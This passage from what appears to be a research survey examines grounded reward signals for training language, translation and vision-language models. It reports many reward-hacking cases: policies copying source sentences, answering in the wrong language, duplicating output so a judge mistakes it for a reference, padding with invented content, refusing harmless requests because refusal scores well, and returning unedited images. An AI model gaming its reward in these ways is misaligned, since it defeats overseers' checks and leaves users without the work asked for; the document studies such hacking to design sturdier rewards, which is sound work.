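The average length of FAITH's biographies fell from 274 words to 3 during supervised training on short answers, before reinforcement learning. The reward therefore didn't cause the collapse, but it didn't reverse it either. On the general prompts, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claims. Its precision was 10.1% when the researchers counted such answers as zero and 78.1% when they excluded them, so how factual the model looks depends largely on the counting rule.

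Both failures show why precision needs to be reported with the number of claims and the refusal rate. They are not evidence against checking claims with documents, because these rewards relied mainly on answer keys.

### Disqualifying answers that avoid the request

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* is designed to keep models from scoring well with vague answers. Each of its 1,719 prompts includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. The judge counts a response as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so a model can't make up for an unsupported claim by adding supported ones.

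A vague response could still pass. When a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the response might be "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports that sentence, but the sentence doesn't explain why revenue fell. The benchmark's judges therefore also assess whether each response adequately addresses the request. If all three judge models rate a response inadequate, it counts as inaccurate even if the report fully supports it.

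This lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The effect may be small because the rule requires a unanimous verdict and removes only the worst responses. The benchmark also compares finished models, whereas a policy in training on the unadjusted score would have much more opportunity to learn evasive answers. Since the test checks only whether a response does enough, it doesn't discourage true but irrelevant material.

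On this second task, all three judges matched human labels better when they received only the user's request and the response, without the document. Deciding whether a response addresses a request may not require the document, and thousands of extra words may distract the judge.

The groundedness judges were fairly lenient. The designers tested seven prompts for each judge model and kept the one that best matched human labels overall. Even with those prompts, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the inaccurate responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. The models also rated their own responses about 3 points higher on average than other models' responses, which is why the benchmark combines three judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps the same prompts but updates the judge models.

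### Grounding rewards that improved answers

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer questions that require facts from several documents. Their method, CRAFT, does not change the search system and gives the policy a fixed set of retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant. The policy writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons from them and gives a short answer.

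The reward has four parts. A simple program checks the format, compares the listed documents with the ones known to contain the evidence, and compares the final answer with the correct one. A language-model judge then answers four yes-or-no questions:

- Does the reasoning follow the plan?
- Does it cite only the listed documents?
- Does the answer follow from the reasoning?
- Do the cited documents support the claims?

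The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy on three question sets. The first number in each cell is the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, and the second is the share of outputs that the judge rated faithful.

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% / 58.5% | 56.5% / 83.3% | 57.9% / 76.9% |
| Every reward except the judge's | 51.5% / 82.0% | 62.5% / 94.8% | 76.5% / 94.7% |
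| Every reward | 53.1% / 83.9% | 64.1% / 96.3% | 78.2% / 96.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the rewards that used known answers and documents. On average across the output formats tested, the judge's reward added 1.75 points of exact match and 1.89 points of faithfulness. The same judge model supplied the reward and scored faithfulness, so the faithfulness scores can't rule out hacking. The gain in exact match is more convincing because measuring it doesn't involve the judge.

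Human annotators also checked whether the cited documents supported the claims in 500 of the trained policy's outputs on MuSiQue. The judge passed 400 outputs on this criterion and the humans passed 392. Although these totals are close, the judge passed 25 of the 108 outputs that the humans rejected, a false-positive rate of 23%. Without the same comparison from before training, we can't tell whether the rate rose.

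Fixed passages alone don't explain this success. Pham and colleagues also used fixed passages, but their policies learned to copy or to write very little when the only reward was the share of supported sentences. Switching to preference optimization reduced the damage, but copied text still rose from 38.8% to 53.4% and exact match fell from 45.5% to 41.8%. In CRAFT, a policy that refuses or gives a vague answer loses the reward for a correct one, so policies are probably much less likely to learn those shortcuts.

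Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's reasoning less faithful. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained medical agents that retrieve their own evidence. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the share of fabricated justifications rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Rewarding faithfulness as well cut it to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. An entailment model measured faithfulness, and it could miss misleading emphasis or omitted warnings. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) likewise reports that training small models only on final answers made their reasoning less faithful even when the answers were correct, and that rewarding individual steps helped.

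Each of these studies combined a groundedness check with a separate test of whether the answer was correct. This combination is consistent with the failures of rewards that only count supported claims or sentences, but no experiment has compared all these designs under the same conditions.

### Training judges to use retrieved documents

General reward models often judge RAG answers poorly because their training data rarely requires them to consult a document. To address this, *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc et al., 2025) built 4,000 training pairs from an existing question-answering dataset. When the documents contained the answer, the preferred response addressed the question and was supported by the documents, while the rejected one missed the question or made unsupported claims. When the documents lacked the answer, the preferred response said so and the rejected one tried to answer anyway.

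The resulting models scored between 70.0% and 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, the benchmark from *Does Context Matter?*. These models score each response separately, so guessing would get 50%. The best existing reward model of the same type reached 59.7%, although it was trained on 20 times as many pairs. The largest improvement was on questions that the documents couldn't answer. A 24-billion-parameter RAGferee model correctly scored the refusal higher 81.6% of the time, compared with 23.2% for that existing model.

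Coman and colleagues also trained versions without the documents. These scored only 52.3% to 56.9%, which suggests that the documents, and not just the new response pairs, produced most of the improvement. The pairs weren't exactly the same, however, because the researchers also had to drop factual support as a criterion for choosing them.

On another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, the existing reward models instead beat the RAGferee models. When the researchers removed the documents, the existing models lost only about 4 points and the RAGferee models improved. Coman and colleagues suspect that many of the documents in that benchmark are irrelevant or unhelpful. A high score on a retrieval benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge uses documents. Coman and colleagues haven't tested whether their reward models stay reliable when a policy trains against them.

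### Checking citations

A citation verifier checks whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in this role on one long report, which covered 25 topics and contained 624 pairs of claims and citations. They altered about 60% of the claims that had citations, for example by changing dates, reversing cause and effect, or mixing true and false details.

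The judges answered two separate questions about each page, whether it was relevant and whether it supported the claim. In one example, a calculus textbook cited for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum was relevant but contradicted the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum. Asking separately prevents a citation from counting as proof just because it is on the right topic, although the judges often confused the two questions.

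The judges rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims and nearly all of the reversed statements. They also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the cited page did support. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in their scores for factual support were within the margin of error.

Using such a strict judge as a reward might teach a policy to hedge or cite less, as Leung and colleagues warn. It might also encourage copying, since wording close to the source should be easier to confirm. But nobody trained a policy on these judges, and the altered claims came from a fixed list of 19 strategies. A policy under training would keep producing whichever errors the judges missed, so the roughly 14% of subtle edits they accepted could matter more than the judges' high overall detection rate.

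## Translations checked against the source sentence

Translation avoids several of the problems with retrieved documents. The judge always has the source, which is often a single sentence and contains everything the output should say, and the policy can't choose or edit it. Scoring a translation against the source alone is called quality estimation, and it works even for sentences nobody has translated before. Policies trained against such judges have still learned to stop translating.

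### Scoring with and without a human translation

The oldest metrics don't use the source sentence. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and spBLEU does the same with pieces of words. COMET is a learned metric, made by training a multilingual language model to predict human quality ratings from the source, the translation and a human reference (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). CometKiwi, the quality-estimation version, omits the reference.

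| Metric | Uses the source | Uses a human translation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, spBLEU | No | Yes |
| BLEURT | No | Yes |
| COMET | Yes | Yes |
| CometKiwi | Yes | No |
| xCOMET, MetricX-24 | Yes | Optional |

xCOMET also marks the parts of a translation that contain errors. MetricX-24 predicts an error score from 0 to 25, which becomes a reward between −25 and 0 when researchers reverse the sign. Accepting optional references seems to cost little accuracy. Juraska and colleagues found that a version of MetricX-25 trained only with references did slightly better than their hybrid version, but they chose the hybrid as their main entry because many test sentences had no reference.

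### Training on MetricX alone

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations, so they trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca on untranslated text, with MetricX-24 as the judge. They used GRPO to compare eight of the model's translations of each sentence. They tested 1,414 language directions, all into or out of seven languages that included English, Arabic and Swahili.

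The share of the policy's outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% afterward. For translations into the seven languages, spBLEU fell from 18.81 to 3.27. In some directions, the policy repeated the source sentence instead of translating it.

Repeating the source works because MetricX mainly compares meaning, which an exact copy preserves completely, so the copy gets a perfect score. The metric received only the source and the output, without the language the user wanted. In the notation used earlier, the score was r(x, y), without the request q. Copying is also an exploit in summarization, but a copied article at least gives the reader accurate information in the right language, while a copied source sentence is useless as a translation.

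Outputs that paraphrase the source or translate it into the wrong language can also get a better score than they deserve. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about the founding of the doorbell company Ring into Chinese. MetricX scored a reworded English sentence highest, at −0.66, compared with −3.59 for a Japanese translation and −3.70 for a Chinese version with invented details.

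In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a source-only version of COMET to score translations of a Chinese heading about the rule of drinking Red Label whisky. The correct English translation scored 2.84, a German translation scored 4.58, and an English translation followed by five invented drinking tips scored 5.60. Such errors were rare early in training but could surge later, because the method trained on the highest-scoring of several translations.

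In Liu and colleagues' preliminary experiments, a much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned a different exploit. It wrote its translation twice in every output. MetricX-24 takes the source, the translation and an optional reference as one continuous text, so Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a human reference that matched the translation perfectly. In one output, a label meaning "Chinese translation" separated the two copies. The larger models didn't learn this exploit.

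Both exploits depend on the input. Copying the source counts against premise 4, that an output passing the check does the task. Imitating a reference counts against premise 5, because the policy produced text that the judge mistook for trusted material. Keeping the reference in a separate field that the policy can't write to might prevent this.

### Checking the words and the language

Liu and colleagues' repair adds two checks. The first uses word alignment, in which an embedding model pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If there are A pairs, m source words and n words in the translation, then:

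precision = A/n

recall = A/m

F1 = 2A/(m + n)

Invented words lower precision, and omissions lower recall. The other check uses a language identifier. The combined reward is:

reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1, otherwise

Suppose a source sentence has 20 words, and a sound translation has 22 words, 18 aligned pairs and a MetricX score of −3. Its F1 is 36/42, or 0.86, so its reward is −3 + 17.1 = 14.1. The table compares this translation with a padded one and with a copy of the source. The scores for the two translations are illustrative.

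| Output | MetricX alone | F1 | MetricX and alignment | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound translation | −3.0 | 0.86 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| The same with 15 invented words | −2.5 | 0.63 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Source sentence, copied | 0.0 | 1.00 | 20.0 | −25.0 |

Word alignment moves the sound translation ahead of the padded one, but it also widens the copy's lead over the sound translation from 3 points to 5.9, because every copied word aligns with itself. Only the language check removes the advantage of copying the source sentence.

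A policy could still copy a few words and translate the rest. Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that their language identifier often missed such mixtures. They added a tool that removes words in another language before the reward calculates the alignment score, so copied words earn no credit.

The next table shows the effect of each part of the reward. The last two columns cover translations into the seven languages. In this test, xCOMET used a human reference, and the researchers gave outputs in the wrong language the minimum xCOMET score.

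| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.67% | 83 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| MetricX, language check and alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The language check stopped most of the wrong-language outputs, but spBLEU remained well below its starting value. Liu and colleagues attribute this to over-translation, meaning added content. This policy's translations averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for human translations. But the untrained model's outputs were even longer, so length alone can't explain the drop. xCOMET scores were slightly higher for this policy than for the one trained with the full reward, even though xCOMET compared the outputs with human references.

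The ablation doesn't include a policy trained with word alignment but without the language check, so the evidence that alignment encourages copying comes from the preliminary experiments and the formula itself.

As Liu and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 20, spBLEU on a validation set rose from 12.88 to 19.71, while xCOMET and MetricX scores got slightly worse. At 25, all three were worse than at 20. They chose the weight by spBLEU because training on a learned metric can inflate the scores of similar metrics. spBLEU compares outputs with human translations, so tuning the weight required them even though the reward itself does not.

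Native speakers chose the trained model's translations from Azerbaijani to Portuguese 42% of the time and the original model's 24% of the time. From English to Kannada, they chose the trained model's 51% of the time and the original's 10%. These preferences are useful evidence because the reward and the count of wrong-language outputs both relied on the same language identifier, so a policy that fooled it would have scored well on both.

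### Whether a human reference helps

Comparing an output with a human reference in the target language should reveal whether the output is just a copy of the source sentence. BLEU gives such a copy a low score because it shares few words with the reference. Learned metrics are also more accurate with references on ordinary translations. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which metrics that used references were among the best at matching human judgments.

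Even with a reference, a learned metric may not detect that a translation is in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues used COMET to score one system's translations from English against Russian references. The Russian translations scored 0.853 and the Ukrainian ones 0.797. The Chinese ones scored 0.536, still higher than the 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source. They recommend identifying the language separately and setting the score to zero if it is wrong.

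The same weakness appeared when He and colleagues trained NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, on a source-only version of COMET. For language pairs with little training data, average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, and the researchers found severe wrong-language errors in the outputs. COMET still rose from 71.2 to 73.6, even with human references, so anyone using it to audit the policy would have concluded that training had worked. When they rejected outputs that were in the wrong language or had an implausible length, BLEURT rose to 65.9 instead.

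Metrics that use only a reference can also be exploited. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained an English-to-German policy to maximize BLEURT, one such metric. The policy learned to write a garbled German hotel review whatever the source sentence was, and it produced one version of this review for 689 of the 3,003 sentences in a test set. The review scored 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". A judge that used the source might have resisted this input-independent exploit.

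However, Yan and colleagues also tested a metric called UniTE with and without the source, keeping the human reference both times. Neither version caused a collapse. When each version's score peaked, BLEU had fallen by 32% without the source and 39% with it. These figures are for English to German only, but they give no sign that adding the source made UniTE safer to train on, and the choice of metric mattered more than whether it used the source.

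Combining a learned metric with BLEU may work better than using the learned metric alone. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that BLEU fell rapidly when they trained only on COMET or CometKiwi, which they attribute to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. When they added BLEU to the COMET reward, both scores rose. The rise in BLEU is weaker evidence than it looks, because BLEU was now part of the reward and no longer an independent check. BLEU can also penalize a good translation for using different words from the reference.

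References can be wrong too. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems with clean references and again with contaminated ones. When names in the references were swapped, chrF and BERTScore, two metrics based on overlap or similarity with the reference, reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems. xCOMET and MetricX reversed 2 or 3. Five of the seven kinds of contamination barely changed the rankings.

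### A judge with 99.5% accuracy

Developers can also train a judge for a single translation task, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did for Chinese video subtitles in *RIVAL*. Their reward model had access to the source when it scored each translation. It learned to prefer GPT-4o's English translations to those of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and chose correctly 99.5% of the time.

The researchers then trained the smaller model against this judge. The reward kept rising, but the policy added content that wasn't in the source and translated worse than a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations. The judge had learned to recognize the policy's original mistakes, but training led the policy to make different ones. High accuracy on the original pairs was therefore a poor predictor of how the judge would perform during training.

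Li and colleagues responded by retraining the reward model between rounds, using the policy's latest translations as the new examples of weak ones. GPT-4o's average rating of the policy's translations was 3.13 before training and 3.26, 3.68 and 3.53 after the three rounds. CometKiwi's score kept rising in the third round while GPT-4o's rating fell. GPT-4o isn't a neutral judge because it also wrote the translations that the reward model learned to prefer.

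For news translation, the researchers gave the reward model a second output, which predicted BLEU from the source and the translation. The table shows scores for English to Chinese.

| Training | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Three rounds, preferences only | 30.14 | 71.91 |
| Three rounds, preferences and predicted BLEU | 39.39 | 72.60 |

In the second row, the policy may have learned to hack the judge or merely to translate more freely. The two scores are not enough to tell which, but Li and colleagues favor the second explanation. Predicting BLEU improved both scores, and the judge no longer needed a reference for each new sentence, though it still needed reference translations for training.

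### Improvement without references

Training on quality estimation sometimes works. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained two sizes of NLLB-200 to translate from English into 13 languages. Half of the reward came from CometKiwi and half from LaBSE, which represents the source and the translation as vectors and measures how similar they are.

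In the main experiment, translations into all 13 languages improved on chrF++, which measures overlap with human translations. Traditional Chinese gained the most, 5.03 points with the larger model. Annotators who compared 50 pairs of Traditional Chinese translations from the smaller model preferred the trained model's version 68% of the time and the untrained model's 8%. Annotators had no clear preference for Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where the chrF++ gains were smaller.

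LaBSE has the same loophole as MetricX, since a copied sentence has exactly the same vector as its source. The policy apparently didn't exploit this, perhaps because the researchers trained only a small add-on to the model and kept the best checkpoint. The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because NLLB-200 learned to write in the wrong language in He and colleagues' experiments.

For Yoruba, the larger model gained only 0.12 points of chrF++ while its COMET score fell slightly, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking. In a longer training run, the chrF++ score for Tibetan collapsed to below 2 unless the researchers stopped early. Late in that run, all the candidates for a sentence scored almost the same. GRPO divides reward differences by their spread within a group, so tiny differences caused large, harmful updates. The researchers conclude that the underlying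 limit was how well the reward could distinguish better translations from worse ones, not the training algorithm.

### Choosing and evaluating with related metrics

Many translation systems use a metric to choose among several candidate translations, then report scores from the same metric or a similar one. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, studied how this affects the scores. They generated 20 translations of each sentence and used COMET to pick the one that agreed best with the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The table compares this method with the model's ordinary output for English to Chinese. Lower MetricX scores are better.

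| Evaluation metric | Ordinary output | Chosen with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| MetricX, with references | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |

COMET scores improved most clearly, but CometKiwi and MetricX scores also improved. Agreement between learned metrics doesn't show that the translations got better, because these metrics often share training data and model designs, and may share errors. Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human ratings and found that choosing translations with COMET inflated COMET scores relative to the human ratings. A learned metric is therefore a poor hidden check if it resembles the one used for training or selection.

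The organizers of WMT, an annual translation competition, similarly warned that their automatic rankings for 2025 may favor systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, and said that human evaluation would replace these rankings (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). One entrant in 2026 instead had candidate translations compete in a round-robin vote. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that this matched human judgments much better than standard metric-based selection.

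The wrong-language problem can also appear without any training, when researchers use metrics only to choose among translations. Kanojia and colleagues needed substitute references for 3,277 documents in the 2026 competition, so they collected up to 26 translations of each document and chose the one with the best combined rank under MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language identifier flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, but nine of these were false alarms that confused Indonesian with Malay. Of the 198 translations chosen for Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian.

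Choosing among the top three candidates by their agreement still left 87 flagged documents, since several translations in the same wrong language can agree with each other. A penalty based on the language identifier's confidence removed all 87, but it also lowered the scores of some correct Indonesian translations.

The metrics were also weakest at distinguishing among good translations, which matters most for selection. They agreed closely with one another across all the candidates, mainly because each scored usable translations above broken ones. Among only the translations that people had rated best in the previous year's competition, Kanojia and colleagues found that the correlation with human ratings was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. A policy that already translates well produces mostly candidates like these, so a judge's errors can easily determine which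 one is selected.

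## Images as the source material

An image that contains everything a judge needs is of little use if the judge can't make out the details. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, when they used human preferences to train a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Their reward model received the image along with each answer but was too weak to catch some of the details the vision-language model invented.

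### Adding captions to the image

The reward model learned from 10,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the answer with fewer claims that the image didn't support. To help it, Sun and colleagues added text about the image to its input, a method they call Factually Augmented RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The added text was five existing captions for general questions and three written explanations of the correct answer for some multiple-choice questions.

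The table compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter policy. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about objects in an image, LLaVA-Bench rates answers more generally, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions that tend to make models invent details. Higher scores are better.

| Training | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
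| Factually Augmented RLHF | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF made the answers more appealing without making them more accurate. Sun and colleagues think the policy gamed the reward model by writing longer answers. The augmented version did better on MMHal-Bench but slightly worse on POPE.

The improvement may not have come from the captions. The augmented method also penalized long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known correct option, and the experiment didn't test these changes separately. If plain RLHF failed because answers got longer, the length penalty alone might have fixed much of the problem. It could also have raised the MMHal-Bench score directly, since Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can do well on that benchmark.

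MMHal-Bench's judge, GPT-4, could not yet accept images through its public interface, so it received the names of objects in the image and a human-written answer instead.

Source material helps only if the judge can read it, so a judge with weak vision may need a text description of the image. But descriptions leave out details. Suppose five captions of a street scene mention a parked motorcycle but not the helmet on its seat. A judge that relies on the captions can't check an answer that calls the helmet red, and it may treat a correct mention of the helmet as an invention. It is therefore safer to add text to the image than to replace the image with text. *UniREditBench* (2025) reports that a judge of edited images agreed best with human experts when it had both an image and a text as references.

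### Reward models that score the text alone

Even a reward model that can read images may not learn to use them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets, each made up of images, questions and pairs of answers. They then removed the images. The table shows how often each reward model chose the better answer on test examples from the dataset it was trained on.

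| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that was never given an image did almost as well as one that was given every image. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the source-independent part of the score captured most of the difference between good and bad answers.

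In POVID, for example, the bad answers are good answers with false details inserted, often about things the question hadn't asked about. A reward model can learn to reject such details without checking whether they are true. Text-only accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of good and bad answers, so length was not the main shortcut.

These shortcuts stopped working on new data. When the researchers tested each reward model on the two datasets it hadn't trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. They also split each new test set by whether a text-only reward model chose correctly. The model that saw the images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. Some of those examples may be harder or mislabeled, so the gap probably overstates the reliance on text.

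Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the one that sees images, and uses its failures to decide which examples matter:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with the image)

Suppose the loss with the image is 0.3. The example gets a weight of 0.75 if the text-only loss is 0.9, but only 0.25 if the text-only loss is 0.1, because the text alone is then almost enough to predict the answer. This weighting raised average accuracy on new data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on familiar data by about one point.

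The difference also mattered when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers. On two benchmarks, the ordinary reward models, which had learned text shortcuts, picked answers that scored worse than the policy's answers without any selection. On LLaVA-Bench, an ordinary reward model trained on POVID lowered the score from 73.3 to 69.6, while the reweighted version raised it to 73.8. On MM-Vet, an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. GPT-4o graded the answers on both benchmarks.

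### Right answers from imaginary horses

Many image questions have a known final answer, so a judge could skip the image and compare the policy's answer with the known one. That comparison doesn't show whether the policy used the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes a policy that could read the answers to its training questions from captions in its prompts. It earned about the same reward as a policy trained without the captions, but when both had only the image, its score rose by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the other policy.

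*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Asked how many horses were in a picture, the policy correctly answered four, but its reasoning showed that it had missed a horse on the far left and counted an imaginary one partly hidden by a fence.

The judge received a full reference solution to catch responses that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A test on 30,000 such responses measured how many the judge rejected when given different material alongside the image and question, which it always had.

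| Judge | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 50.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.6% | 82.1% |

With only the image and the question, the smaller judge missed more than half of the faulty responses. Giving the judge the final answer helped little because every response in the test matched it. Giving it the full solution helped much more and nearly eliminated the larger judge's advantage.

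However, the test favors the judge with the full solution, because Lu and colleagues chose responses that this judge had already rejected and the larger model had agreed were wrong. Human reviewers found real errors in 95.8% of a sample of 1,000, but the test contains no sound responses, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. The 32B judge also accepted 18% of responses that it had rejected before, which suggests that its verdicts aren't very stable.

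The reference solutions came from the same 32B model that served as the judge, not from human experts. The model wrote several solutions to each question, and the researchers kept the best of those that reached the known answer. The judge therefore benefited from seeing its own earlier work, much as judges of math answers did when they committed to an answer first, except that here a trusted answer key had already filtered the work.

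Lu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with this judge. It averaged 66.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 64.7% when the judge had only the final answer. The gain was largest on We-Math, a set of visual math problems, where the score rose from 58.2% to 64.5%. Part of the gain may have come from better feedback, because the judge also wrote reports on failed attempts, which the policy used to try again.

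During training, 8.9% of all responses reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, but the effect on later performance was modest. When the researchers deliberately made such responses 30% of a supervised training set, the We-Math score fell from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the score on a test of high-resolution images did not drop.

### Rewarding the names of objects

A cheaper way to make an image readable is to list what is in it and check answers against the list. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on questions about images where the policy had to decide whether to answer or refuse. They describe three kinds of hacking:

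- Decision hacking: the policy refuses harmless requests because refusal pays.
- Evidence hacking: it mentions visual details to earn credit without basing its answer on them.
- Reward-form hacking: it repeats a high-scoring template whatever the input.

They compared three rewards, none of which looked at the image during training. The outcome-only reward used a label for how risky the request was. It gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it, and 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and −1.5 for refusing it. If a policy thinks a request has a probability p of being risky, refusing earns on average:

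3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

The reward for answering is the negative of this amount, so refusing scores higher whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 36% of requests were risky, so a policy that refused everything would outscore one that answered everything, even before counting the penalty of 0.01 per word, which favored short replies.

The answer-aware reward added credit for words that also appeared in a reference response. The evidence-aware reward added the list of objects, which a large model had extracted from each image beforehand. An average list had 19 entries. For a response that mentions a share s of the list, and in which a share u of the meaningful words appear in neither the list nor the reference response, the additional reward is:

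0.75√s − 1.6u

A response that mentions a quarter of the listed objects earns 0.375 points, and one that mentions all of them earns 0.75, even if everything it says about them is false. If 20% of a response's meaningful words appear in neither text, it loses 0.32 points, even if every word accurately describes the image. The list has the same weakness as the captions.

Yao and colleagues audited the policies using a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as an oracle judge. They gave it the image, the request, the risk label and the reference response. The table shows the share of each trained policy's responses that the oracle classified as hacking.

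| Reward | 2B policy | 4B policy | 8B policy | 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less, and so did policies whose reward included the reference response. The list of objects slightly increased hacking at every policy size. Adding requests on the border between harmless and risky also increased hacking. For the smallest policy, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% with the evidence-aware reward.

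Hacking rates also varied with the training algorithm. In a separate stress test, the reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, another algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest policy to 45.5% for an 8B one.

The oracle counts any needless refusal as hacking, even if the starting policy would also have refused. Yao and colleagues therefore looked separately at responses that the training reward scored above the starting policy's. In several settings, hacking was even more common among these, so the reward was favoring bad responses. The oracle also compared responses before and after training. Even the 32B policy did worse than its starting version on 54.9% of requests when trained with the outcome-only reward, compared with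 26.4% when trained with the answer-aware reward.

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the list with a vision-language judge that looked at the image during training. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, and they conclude that visual evidence helps only when the judge checks it reliably. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the task changed along with the judge. The training judge was also the same model as the oracle, so the oracle wasn't an independent check.

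### Edits that change nothing

In image editing, the policy receives an image and an instruction, such as to change the color of a car, and must follow the instruction without changing anything else. The judge compares the result with the original. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reproduces a judge prompt that requires one score for following the instruction and another for avoiding unnecessary changes. The prompt also includes a warning that the two images may look identical because the edit failed.

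An unchanged image preserves everything and does nothing, so it resembles the copied source sentence in translation. Its effect on training depends on how the designers combine the two scores. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained a judge to score execution and preservation separately, and first used the average of the two as the reward. They later replaced it with:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × preservation)

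The next table applies both formulas to illustrative scores between 0 and 1.

| Output | Execution | Preservation | Average | Later formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good edit | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rough edit | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Original image, unchanged | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A good edit scores highest under either formula. But if a policy can make only a rough edit, it scores higher under the average by returning the original image. The later formula gives no credit for preservation unless the policy also carries out the instruction.

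The results of training followed this pattern. The scores below are from GEdit-Bench, a benchmark of image edits.

| Reward | Following the instruction | Picture quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| 50% execution, 50% preservation | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| 60% execution, 40% preservation | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| Later formula | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

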